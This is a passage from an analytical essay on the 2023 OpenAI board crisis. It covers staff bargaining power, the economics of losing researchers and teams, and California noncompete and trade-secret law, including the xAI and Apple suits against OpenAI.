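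This gave her a strong reason to sign the letter but a much weaker one to leave, as long as the sale might still happen. Once the board had appointed Shear, and Altman had joined Microsoft, an employee who stayed could still lose both her money and her colleagues.

After Altman was reinstated, the press reported that Thrive would go ahead with the sale, which fits this account of the staff's motives. The direct evidence about individuals is more mixed. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity, but his reputation made him an atypical employee.

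Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI and later left, had a different reason for signing. She told the jury she was afraid that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be even less committed to safety, and that she thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. She therefore signed a threat to move to Microsoft in order to prevent that move. Her testimony is one person's account, given more than two years later, but it is consistent with the letter, in which staff asked for a new board and the return of Altman and Brockman, and threatened to move to Microsoft only if the board refused.

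### Why the directors gave way

The exit threat is the obvious explanation for the board's reversal, and the sequence of events mostly supports it. On Sunday night the directors appointed Shear even though they knew that several senior people had resigned and that the executives expected the company to collapse. Over the next day Microsoft offered everyone a job, 97% of the staff signed the letter threatening to leave, and Sutskever changed sides. By late Tuesday the board had a deal with Altman.

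Murati's claim that the directors didn't care if everyone quit seems to conflict with this. She sent it to their opponent during a negotiation, so she may have exaggerated. Or it may have been true on Sunday but mattered less by Monday, when Microsoft's offer meant Altman could rebuild the lab where the directors had no authority.

According to reports from Saturday, the directors had agreed in principle to resign before Microsoft made its offer and before the public letter. If so, the offer and the letter on Monday may have revived a deal that the board had already nearly made, changing the terms and timing more than the outcome.

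Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had a board majority after Sutskever changed sides, although it is sometimes said that they lost it. With Altman and Brockman gone, they were three of the four remaining directors. They could no longer take board decisions by unanimous written consent, although under the 2016 bylaws they could have restored that ability by removing Sutskever. While he remained, one more defection would have split the board two against two, and D'Angelo had already spent Sunday looking for a compromise.

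Sutskever's defection probably did more damage to the board's credibility. He was the only one of the four who worked at the company, and he had compiled the case against Altman. If he no longer supported the dismissal, staff who had never seen the memo had little reason to. He also had more to lose than the other three. He testified that he had raised his concerns about Altman because he feared that OpenAI could be "destroyed", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. After the weekend, keeping Altman out was more likely to destroy the company than bringing him back.

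It is unclear whether the staff would have accepted the decision to remove Altman if the board had explained it. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear reasons from the directors and suspected "jealousies". Murati said under oath that she had pressed them for a fuller explanation and had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, even though he had undermined her and played executives off against each other, according to Bensinger and Babu (2026). She feared that the company would collapse.

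Toner blamed Murati for much of this. She testified that Murati's complaints had contributed materially to the board's decision to dismiss Altman, but that Murati then showed no interest in telling her team so. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati refused to continue as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, although her own support would have done so.

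The board's silence clearly hurt it, but the facts alone would probably not have kept the staff from threatening to leave. Murati and Sutskever, the two executives who knew most about the case against Altman, still signed the letter. Murati had supplied most of the evidence, and the directors had gone through their reasons with her on Sunday. Ordinary employees might have reacted differently if they had learned that the chief technology officer had helped to build the case. The directors never told them, perhaps because it would have exposed the people who had confided in the board.

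Fear may account for some of the signatures. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had been afraid of retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Staff were publicly posting hearts and the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", so it was easy to notice who stayed silent. Of the roughly 270 employees who had not signed at the first count, about nine in ten had signed by the end of Monday. Peer pressure could explain this, but so could people waking up, hearing about the letter and agreeing with it.

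The directors could therefore reasonably discount the 97% signature rate, but not by much. Employees had reason to fear Altman's revenge only if they expected him to be their boss again, at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Those who signed because everyone else was signing might also have left because everyone else was leaving.

Legal exposure is a weaker explanation. The directors could have faced a claim that they had breached their duty of care by rushing a decision on unchecked evidence, and they may well have worried about it. But reinstating Altman wouldn't have changed how they had dismissed him. The operating agreement, which put the mission first, would also have made it hard for investors to sue. In the messages that Field describes, only Altman brings up lawsuits, and he was worried that the board would sue him.

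The failure of the merger talks with Anthropic mattered because a merger would have given the board another leadership team and some protection against losing its own staff. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, recalled that the other directors were much more open to it and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He had fallen out with them, but if his account is right, they were looking for a way to keep Altman out and still have a functioning lab. By Sunday night they had found only Shear to lead the company.

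One case is not enough to separate these causes, because the most important ones arrived within a day of each other. The case shows that a board can hold every legal power it needs and still fail to keep a chief executive out for a week. It is unclear how many employees would have gone to Microsoft, because the board settled before they had to choose. It is also unclear how the staff would have treated a board that had checked its evidence, lined up a successor and won Murati's support before the announcement.

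### The terms of the settlement

The directors still had bargaining power on Tuesday, and the settlement reflects it. Only they could reinstate Altman or elect the new board that the staff were demanding. Without their votes, the staff's remaining option was to move to Microsoft, which few of the people involved seem to have wanted.

| The letter demanded | The settlement provided |
|---|---|
| The resignation of all current directors | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left; D'Angelo stayed |
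| Two new lead independent directors, such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd | Taylor became chair and the economist Larry Summers joined |
| Altman's reinstatement | Altman returned as chief executive, without a board seat |
| Brockman's reinstatement | Brockman returned to the company, without a board seat |

Altman also agreed to an investigation of his conduct. He had repeatedly insisted over the weekend that every director who had voted against him must go, so accepting that D'Angelo would stay was a real concession. Accepting a first new board without either founder was another. The directors failed to make Altman's removal last, which was what they cared about most, but they kept some influence over who would supervise him.

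They shared that influence with others. The jury saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible new directors after the reinstatement. Taylor said in a public statement on 30 November that he intended to "step away" once the transitional work was done (Taylor, 2023). He was still chairman when he testified in May 2026.

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale for the investigation. Its lawyers reviewed 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board had led to the dismissal, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). They concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding is narrower than it sounds, because the old directors could remove Altman even if his conduct did not require it.

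OpenAI published a summary of the review but no full report, which shocked many current and former employees, according to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes. Altman told the magazine he believed that all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had heard the findings in oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said that doubts about the review might lead to another one.

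Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI announced WilmerHale's findings. The settlement had kept him off it for about three and a half months.

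## What a lab loses when its staff leave

OpenAI's directors settled before anyone had to move to Microsoft, so nobody found out what the company would have been worth without its staff. The directors would still have controlled GPT-4, the code that trained it, a contract for Microsoft's computing capacity and a product that millions of people used every week. They had one weekend to guess how long these assets would keep their value with almost nobody left who understood them. Their guess was the term L(q) in the earlier inequality, the loss if a share q of the staff leaves.

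### What stays and what goes

The times in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Part of the lab | When staff leave | How fast it loses value, or how long it takes to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Stay | Keep working, but lose their lead over rivals' models within about a year |
| Code | Stays | Runs at once; goes stale over one or two years without people who understand it |
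| Data | Stay | Last for years, though new data from users stop if the users go |
| Compute contracts | Stay | Last for their full term, and so do the bills |
| Users and brand | Mostly stay | Months to years, or less if the service breaks down |
| Unwritten know-how | Goes | Six months to two years to rebuild with experienced hires |
| Research judgement | Goes | Years to develop; a lab can hire it faster, at a high price |
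| Working teams | Go | Two years or more of working together |

When staff leave, a lab keeps its models and compute contracts, but these lose value over time. A lab that lost all its researchers could still sell the same service the next day, provided that enough engineers remained to run it. By the following year, however, customers would be comparing its old model with other labs' new ones. The compute contracts could become a burden much sooner, because the lab would owe the money whether or not anyone could put the chips to use.

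Know-how is harder to specify. A training run produces thousands of signals, and an experienced engineer knows which alarming ones to ignore. She also remembers failed ideas, which people rarely write up. A competent newcomer could rediscover most of this from the code and the logs, but would repeat some expensive mistakes. The knowledge of those who leave also becomes outdated, because they no longer see how the lab's methods change.

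Research judgement, the ability to choose which experiment deserves a month of computing time, probably ages more slowly. It is also rarer.

### Scientists against laboratories

Germany in the 1930s and 1940s allows an unusually direct comparison of losing people and losing equipment. The Nazi government dismissed scientists from the universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing targeted departments based on how well their research was going, which helps separate the effect of each loss from the effects of a department's other problems.

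Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, calculated that losing 10% of a department's human capital cut its output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output ordinarily varies). Losing 10% of its physical capital to bombing cut output by 0.05 standard deviations. The loss of people therefore did about four times as much damage at first, and it lasted, whereas departments recovered from the bombing. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, similarly attribute most of the fall in Ukrainian research output during the current war to the loss of people, and judge that equipment is easier to replace.

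A board should be cautious about applying the four-to-one ratio to an AI lab, because a German chemist in 1933 needed far less equipment than someone training a frontier model. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) begin a study of physical capital in research with Pasteur's remark that scientists without laboratories are "soldiers without arms". The remark fits AI better than it fits most of the fields the Nazis purged. An AI researcher who leaves for somewhere without chips takes very little with her. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. Money can replace buildings and chips within a few years, but replacing a group of good scientists takes much longer. However, a lab in San Francisco can recruit from half a dozen competitors, which a German university in 1935 could not.

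### The loss of one important colleague

Economists have also studied scientists' sudden deaths because, unlike resignations, they are not career decisions. A scientist may resign because her lab is already in decline.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 scientists, from a group of 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, who had died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. It compared their coauthors on medical school faculties (5,267 pairs of coauthor and elite scientist) with similar coauthors of elite scientists who had not died. The surviving coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

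The loss per coauthor was small, but each star had about 47 such coauthors. If they were equally productive, their combined loss equaled the work of two to four of them, on top of the star's own work.

The reason for the loss matters more to a board than the percentage. Coauthors of stars who were well connected to funding bodies did no worse than other coauthors, so losing access to money and influence does not seem to explain it. Coauthors whose topics were closest to the star's lost the most. Azoulay and his colleagues conclude that the surviving coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

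An AI lab's chief scientist may supply ideas to colleagues as academic stars do, but to more people and at closer range. If so, one resignation could slow down dozens of researchers who stay. But academic stars usually have their own laboratories and a narrow specialism, while a large AI lab has several senior people working on the same model, so it may be better able to cover for one who leaves.

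The later paper *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) complicates this. It found that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published markedly more. The loss hurt the group but didn't necessarily hurt the field. When a lab loses staff, new people might bring better ideas, but they might well be working for a rival.

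### The loss of a team

Most people who leave a lab are not stars. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) studied ordinary inventors. They combined American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 and identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications, and compared the co-inventors of the two groups.

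Eight years after a co-inventor's death, surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than the comparison group. Their patents, weighted by citations from later patents, were down 15%. Most of that decline was in work the two would have done together. The size of the loss depended on how closely they had collaborated, and the evidence suggests that a partnership's value builds up over successive projects rather than coming from a lucky match at the start.

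Jaravel and his colleagues also checked inventors who had the same employer as the deceased but had never shared a patent with them, and found no sign that disruption of the firm explained the losses. This should reassure a board facing a few scattered resignations, since the damage stays within small groups. But a study of single deaths can't measure the effect of a walkout, because a firm that easily absorbs one loss may not have enough people left to absorb a hundred.

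Resigning also differs from dying because colleagues who resign together can keep working together. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that after corporate bankruptcies, inventors who had depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents. However, past collaborators were likely to move to the same new employer, and those who did became more productive. If OpenAI's staff had all moved to Microsoft together, Microsoft would have gained the working teams that OpenAI lost.

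### Whether the leavers can do it again elsewhere

The most useful evidence on this comes from Wall Street. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. It counted analysts as stars if institutional investors polled by a trade magazine had ranked them among the best in their sector. Analysts suited the study because most lived around New York and could change banks without changing city, sector or clients.

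Those who switched saw their performance fall by about 20% on average, and they had not regained the old level five years later. The result depended heavily on where they went and with whom:

| How the analyst moved | What happened to performance |
|---|---|
| To a bank with weaker resources | Among the largest declines, lasting at least five years |
| Alone | Also among the largest declines |
| To a bank with similar resources | A decline for two years |
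| To a bank with better resources | No significant decline |
| With other members of the team | No significant decline |

The last two rows come from *Can They Take It With Them?*, a later paper on the portability of analysts' performance. These are the rows that should worry a board, because Microsoft's offer in November 2023 very closely matched the conditions under which the analysts lost nothing. It would have let OpenAI's staff move with their teammates to a company that ran the data centres they already used and held rights to their research.

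Moving together did not always work, though. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 people to County NatWest. Most left within two years because they couldn't rebuild what they had at Drexel. Barclays' investment bank hired 40 of Drexel's analysts and salespeople and gave up on the plan after heavy losses. Even in ordinary cases, 36% of the hired stars left within three years.

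Changing jobs may not have caused all of the average fall. Analysts become stars in an unusually good year, and the next year will often be worse wherever they work. That would not explain why people who moved in teams escaped the fall. A bigger problem with comparing analysts to AI researchers is that an analyst's report is largely one person's work, while training a frontier model takes hundreds of people and an enormous amount of hardware. The employer's resources therefore probably matter more in AI than they did on Wall Street, and a researcher who joins a lab with few chips should expect to do worse than the analysts did.

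### What has happened at AI labs

No AI lab has yet lost nearly everyone against its board's will, but several have lost important people.

| Who left | What stayed | The lab afterwards | The leavers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and several colleagues, from OpenAI, 2020–21 | GPT-3, Microsoft's money and computing capacity, most staff | Released ChatGPT in November 2022 | Founded Anthropic and released its first Claude model in March 2023 |
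| Two founders and most of the staff of Inflection, to Microsoft, 2024 | The company, its models and some staff | Turned to business customers and stopped competing at the frontier | Formed the core of a new consumer AI division |
| Several OpenAI researchers, to Meta, 2025 | Models, users, most researchers | Released GPT-5 that August | Joined a new lab that released its first model in April 2026 |
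| Mira Murati and others from OpenAI, 2024–25 | Models, users, most researchers | Kept releasing leading models and rehired three of the leavers | Founded Thinking Machines Lab, then lost three of its founding team |
| All 11 of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI, by March 2026 | Musk, the data centres, the Grok models | Musk announced a rebuild; a new Grok model followed in August | Scattered |

The Anthropic case comes closest to a clean split, and it suggests that the worst damage can take years to appear. A board counting only the first year's losses would have thought them small. OpenAI went on to release its most successful product without the people who left, but they built a company that now competes with it for customers and researchers. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors either approached that company about a merger or were approached by it.

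Inflection lost the largest share of its staff. Microsoft hired most of its roughly 70 employees in March 2024, four months after offering jobs to everyone at OpenAI, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection survived as a much smaller and different kind of business. The departures were only part of the cause. Inflection had spent heavily on a chatbot that remained far behind ChatGPT, and its leaders may have left because they no longer expected it to catch up.

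The release of GPT-5 is weak evidence that Meta's hiring did OpenAI no harm, because most of the work on a model happens long before its release. The people Meta hired that summer may well have contributed to GPT-5. It is also hard to credit them with Meta's next model, because Meta was spending enormous sums on chips and had put new managers in charge.

The effect of departures is even harder to isolate at xAI. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-March that nine of the 11 co-founders other than Musk had left, along with about a dozen senior engineers, and that these departures had stalled the company's biggest AI project. The other two co-founders left by the end of the month. But SpaceX had bought xAI on 2 February, and The Next Web (2026) found the timing of the departures difficult to separate from that takeover. One co-founder, Jimmy Ba, reportedly resigned amid tension over demands for better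 models. If so, poor results were driving people out as well as resulting from their departures.

Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reports that more than 50 people working on Grok left after the takeover, through layoffs and firings as well as resignations. Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), which could explain the turnover or excuse it. The company still released Grok 4.6 in August 2026 and claimed that it matched leading rivals, 9to5Mac reported that month. Even if xAI overstated the model's performance, the release suggests that a lab can survive the loss of its founders, at least while the owner who controls it stays and can pay for replacements.

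Thinking Machines has gained from departures at other labs and has also lost staff of its own. Murati founded it after leaving OpenAI, and investors valued it at $12 billion. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer, went back to OpenAI with Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Fortune (2026) describes all three as members of the founding team. Accounts of Zoph's exit conflict. The Decoder cites reporting that Thinking Machines had fired him, while Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) quotes Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, as saying his return had been "in the works for several weeks". Murati appointed a successor at once, and her company has since hired some of the people who left xAI.

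Departures are often partial and temporary. OpenAI got three experienced people back after little more than a year, and the startup they left could recruit from another lab in trouble. This movement between labs makes it easier for a board to replace a few people. It would help much less if hundreds left in one week, because the same rivals would be bidding for the remaining staff.

### Whether AI makes the staff easier to replace

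In November 2023, people wrote nearly all of OpenAI's code. Since then, much of that work has moved to AI systems, which the lab would keep if its staff left.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September the company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

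OpenAI and Anthropic are both reporting on themselves, and both have reasons to sound advanced. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A model's share of merged code is also a poor measure of how much value it adds, because a thousand routine lines count for more than the ten that fix a training run. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that a person still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

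If the figures are roughly right, a board can probably withstand more departures than it once could. Work that used to stop when an engineer left can now continue on the lab's own machines. Engineers who work through AI agents also leave a written record of instructions and corrections, from which a successor could learn some of what only those engineers used to know.

The other interpretation is that automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. Both interpretations can be true, as in a hypothetical 100-day project where programmers spend 80 days writing code and senior researchers spend 20 deciding what to try. AI then cuts the coding to eight days, but deciding what to try still takes 20. In this example, losing half of either group doubles the time its part of the work takes.

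| | Nobody leaves | Half the programmers leave | Half the senior researchers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 days | 180 days | 120 days |
| After automation | 28 days | 36 days | 48 days |

Before automation, losing half the programmers made the project take 80% longer, and losing half the senior researchers made it take 20% longer. After automation, losing half the programmers adds only 29%, while losing half the senior researchers adds 71%. The power to hurt the lab by leaving has therefore moved from a large group, the programmers, to a small one, the senior researchers. The lab is faster than before in every case, but this helps little if its rivals have automated too.

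The independent evidence favours this second reading, for now. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the pattern resembles a finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, so something other than writing code was holding up the releases.

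This could change quickly, because OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that system could choose good experiments as well as run them, the lab would keep its research judgement when staff left, and a walkout would be a much weaker threat. But the people who left would have similar systems wherever they went. With good agents and plenty of chips, a group of 50 might rebuild in months what once took 500 people years.

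### From 770 people to about 4,500

OpenAI had 770 employees at the time of the letter and about 4,500 by 2026, though the later figure is much rougher. Thirty per cent of the staff was 231 people in 2023 and would be about 1,350 now.

The number of people who are hard to replace has probably grown more slowly than total headcount, because a company that sells to businesses worldwide hires many salespeople, lawyers and support staff. Suppose, for illustration, that this group had 60 people in 2023 and has 150 today. Its share of the staff would have fallen from about 8% to about 3%. A rival could hire all 150 without taking on the other 4,350 employees, for a fraction of what Microsoft's offer to everyone might have cost.

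When the key group is a smaller share of the staff, a small walkout is more dangerous and a nearly unanimous letter is less informative. In 2023 only 23 employees had not signed, so in a key group of 60 (an invented figure), at least 37 had signed. If 97% of today's staff signed a letter, the 135 who didn't could include all but 15 of a key group of 150 (also invented), so the directors would have to check who had signed before they worried about the total.

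### Estimates of the loss

The estimates below are judgements about OpenAI in 2026. They assume that staff leave within a few weeks of one another, mostly for well-equipped rivals, and that computing suppliers honour their contracts.

| Share leaving | People | Research output lost in the first year | Company value lost | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 225 | 2–40% | 0–15% | Months, or over a year if the key group goes |
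| 30% | 1,350 | 25–75% | 15–50% | One to two years |
| 90% | 4,050 | 90–100% | 60–90% | Perhaps never, as a leading lab |

The range for 5% is wide because the loss depends on who leaves. If the departures are spread evenly across the company, the loss should be smaller than the share of staff who leave, since colleagues can cover for them and the company can hire from other labs. The upper figure assumes that about half of the key group leaves. Hart and Moore thought a project could no longer manage after losing that many, although xAI's record suggests that a rich owner can overcome such a loss.

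At 30%, the damage to teams becomes the main problem. If people leave at random, a team of five has a 77% chance of staying intact when 5% of the staff go (0.95^5), but only a 17% chance when 30% go. Real departures would be less random because friends would leave together, sparing some teams and removing others entirely. The low end of the range allows for this, and for the possibility that most leavers come from outside research.

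If 90% of staff left, the lab would stop doing frontier research, and the remaining 450 people would struggle to keep the products running. The company would still have some value because it would keep its users and a model that remained competitive for some months, and it might sell or sublet its computing capacity. Inflection, the nearest precedent, was left with a licence fee and a modest business. OpenAI has far more customers, so the estimate is less than a total loss.

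The earlier model of an employee's choice assumed that equity falls in proportion to departures, so a 90% walkout turns $5 million into $500,000. On these estimates, the employee's equity would still be worth between $500,000 and $2 million. An employee who could get $3.5 million by leaving would still go. The remaining assets would reduce the loss to the Foundation, as the company's largest charitable owner, much more than they would help the directors keep staff.

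## Why leaving is cheap for researchers in California

Many American employers use a noncompete, a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a competitor, often for a year. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, where courts will not enforce a noncompete against an ordinary employee. This holds down c, the moving cost in the earlier model of an employee's choice, which an enforceable noncompete could multiply.

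### Section 16600

California's ban on noncompete agreements dates from 1872 and is now section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) reproduces the text, which voids a contract so far as it stops someone from doing lawful work of any kind. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. A researcher who sells her startup to OpenAI can therefore sign a valid noncompete as part of the sale, but a colleague who just took a job there cannot.

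Federal courts used to let employers enforce "narrow" restraints that left most of a market open. The California Supreme Court rejected this in Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008). Raymond Edwards was a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. According to Proskauer's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP, 142 Cal. App. 4th 603 (2006)* (2006), his contract barred him, for 18 months after leaving, from working for any client he had served in his last 18 months. He could have worked for anyone else, but the court still held the restraint void. According to Crowell & Moring's *California Supreme Court Leaves Intact Broad Prohibitions On Enforceability Of Non-compete Agreements* (2008), the only exceptions left were those in the statute.

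Two further laws took effect on 1 January 2024. One of them, AB 1076, wrote the Edwards ruling into section 16600 and made it unlawful to put a void noncompete in an employment contract. It also required employers to tell affected staff by 14 February 2024 that their existing noncompetes were void. These notices were useful because a void clause can still deter employees from leaving. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) found that employees cited noncompetes as a reason for turning down rivals' offers even in states that did not enforce them.

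The other law, SB 699, makes a void noncompete unenforceable in California wherever and whenever the employee signed it, and lets the employee sue an employer who tries to enforce it. Courts in other states may still enforce the noncompete. Michael Hermalyn left the betting company DraftKings in 2024 and moved to California to work for a competitor. A federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law and upheld an order that kept him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year.

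Both laws took effect six weeks after OpenAI's staff signed their letter, so the directors were still dealing with section 16600 as the court had interpreted it in 2008. The new laws would not have changed the result for employees in San Francisco.

An employer without a noncompete might still try to block a former employee's move by arguing that the employee cannot do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. Some states accept this argument, known as inevitable disclosure, but a California appeals court rejected it in Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002). In that case, a lock manufacturer wanted to stop its vice-president of sales from working for a direct competitor. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains that the court thought inevitable disclosure would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a noncompete after the fact. The ruling matters a great deal in AI research, where almost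 any useful job at a rival lab would draw on what the researcher already knows.

### What still binds someone who leaves

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method can qualify. An engineer who downloads her employer's code before resigning can face an injunction, damages and possibly prosecution. Engineers should not face these penalties for taking only their general skill and experience with them, though in practice it is hard to distinguish general knowledge of what works from a trade secret.

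Most technology employees also sign a confidentiality agreement and an agreement that assigns their inventions to the employer. Both are enforceable under section 16600, within limits. California courts have struck down confidentiality terms so broad that they kept people out of their field, and an employer generally cannot claim what a former employee invents at her next job.

Officers have further duties while they are still employed. In Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen (1966), the president of a legal publisher secretly helped a rival recruit the publisher's staff and passed on details of their pay. The California Supreme Court held him liable, though it accepted that an officer may prepare to compete before resigning. OpenAI's directors weakened this protection by dismissing Altman, who then no longer owed the company an officer's loyalty and could recruit more or less openly. Mira Murati was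 at greater legal risk because she signed the letter while still an executive. But she had asked the board to settle, which is different from secretly recruiting for Microsoft, and it is hard to see what damages OpenAI could have claimed when nobody had moved.

California law is unsettled on whether employees can be held to a promise not to recruit former colleagues after leaving. In 1985 a state appeals court upheld such a promise by an executive. In 2018 another appeals court refused to enforce a similar promise by recruiters of travelling nurses and doubted that the 1985 decision was still valid after Edwards. Several federal judges have since applied the 2018 ruling to other occupations. Edwards's contract barred him from recruiting Andersen's staff, but he did not challenge that clause, so the state's highest court has yet to decide the question.

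### The suits over hiring by OpenAI

Elon Musk's xAI has tested these rules against a former engineer and against OpenAI. Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reports xAI's allegations that Xuechen Li, who had worked on its chatbot Grok, accepted a job at OpenAI in July 2025 and sold $7 million of xAI stock. xAI also claimed that he copied its secrets on the day of his second share sale and resigned three days later. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports xAI's claim that he confessed in a handwritten note the following month.

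In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin barred Li from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of its files. OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. Leaving therefore cost Li at least the whole value of the new job, and his lawyer was also worried about a criminal case. But xAI's case against him was based on the copying, and xAI could not have kept him out of OpenAI for what he remembered.

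xAI's suit against OpenAI alleged that eight people had left for OpenAI in quick succession, that several had dealt with the same recruiter over the encrypted app Signal, and that some had downloaded files while negotiating their offers. Lin dismissed the claims on 24 February 2026 and wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). The earlier order had also hurt xAI's case, because OpenAI could hardly have used the knowledge of an engineer who never started work there.

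xAI tried again with a narrower claim, that Li had revealed Grok's training techniques in a presentation to OpenAI during his recruitment. Lin dismissed this in June without leave to amend. Even if Li did reveal secrets, she held, a company that passively receives them has not "acquired" them in the sense the federal statute requires, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*. Nor does asking a new hire to talk about past work amount to encouraging theft.

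xAI, now called SpaceXAI, filed an appeal in July 2026. On the same day OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued to discourage its staff from leaving, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reports. On 30 September Lin refused, because xAI's allegations had fallen short without being "objectively specious", in the words of Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*. A former employer can therefore lose twice in front of the same judge and still leave the other side with a seven-figure bill. OpenAI can afford that. An engineer who gets sued personally would want a promise that her new employer will pay.

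Apple has had more success with its suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026 over hardware secrets. It alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief told Apple staff to bring designs and prototypes to job interviews, which would mean OpenAI sought the secrets rather than passively receiving them. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, by Apple's count in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. At a hearing on 14 October, a federal judge said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for inspection, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. The reported terms restrict what OpenAI may do with information, but they don't stop any of the former Apple employees from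 working there.

AI cases are also harder to prove. A company that loses a customer list can see when a competitor starts calling its customers, but an AI company can rarely tell from outside whether a rival used any of its training methods to build a model.

Trade secret law would have given OpenAI's board especially little protection in November 2023. Microsoft, which was offering to hire OpenAI's staff, already had rights to much of OpenAI's research. The board would have had to identify secrets that Microsoft was not entitled to and find evidence that someone had taken them there.

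### How much the rule changes mobility

In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, Ronald Gilson (1999) argued that section 16600 helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not, so engineers in California moved more freely between firms and took their know-how with them. Gilson's comparison of the two regions and their legal histories made his explanation plausible but couldn't rule out others, such as a more relaxed business culture.

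*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) used a monthly government survey to track how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers. Living in Silicon Valley raised the monthly rate by 0.8 percentage points, or about 40% of the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often as those in the Valley, which suggests a statewide cause. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, although section 16600 covers them too. The law seems to matter mainly where firms compete for the same specialised skills, and AI research is an extreme case of that.

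The best natural experiment on noncompetes comes from Michigan, which had banned them since 1905. In 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust law that repealed the ban, apparently by accident. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to compare inventors in Michigan with those in states that still did not enforce noncompetes. Job mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states. The effect was roughly twice as large for inventors with narrow technical specialties or skills specific to their firm.

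Patent records show a move only if the inventor patents again, so the study will have missed some moves. Michigan's car industry was also changing in those years, though the comparison allowed for that. Evidence from Hawaii, which made the opposite change, fits the result. After the state banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015, mobility rose by 11% and new hires' pay by 4%, according to *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022).

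These effects are moderate. If the ban on noncompetes changes ordinary departures by something like 10 or 20%, it can't by itself explain why 97% of a company would threaten to leave. But the studies measured people who decided separately whether to leave. In a walkout, a small change in how easily each person can leave can determine whether enough people go that the rest follow.

### Where noncompetes still bind AI researchers

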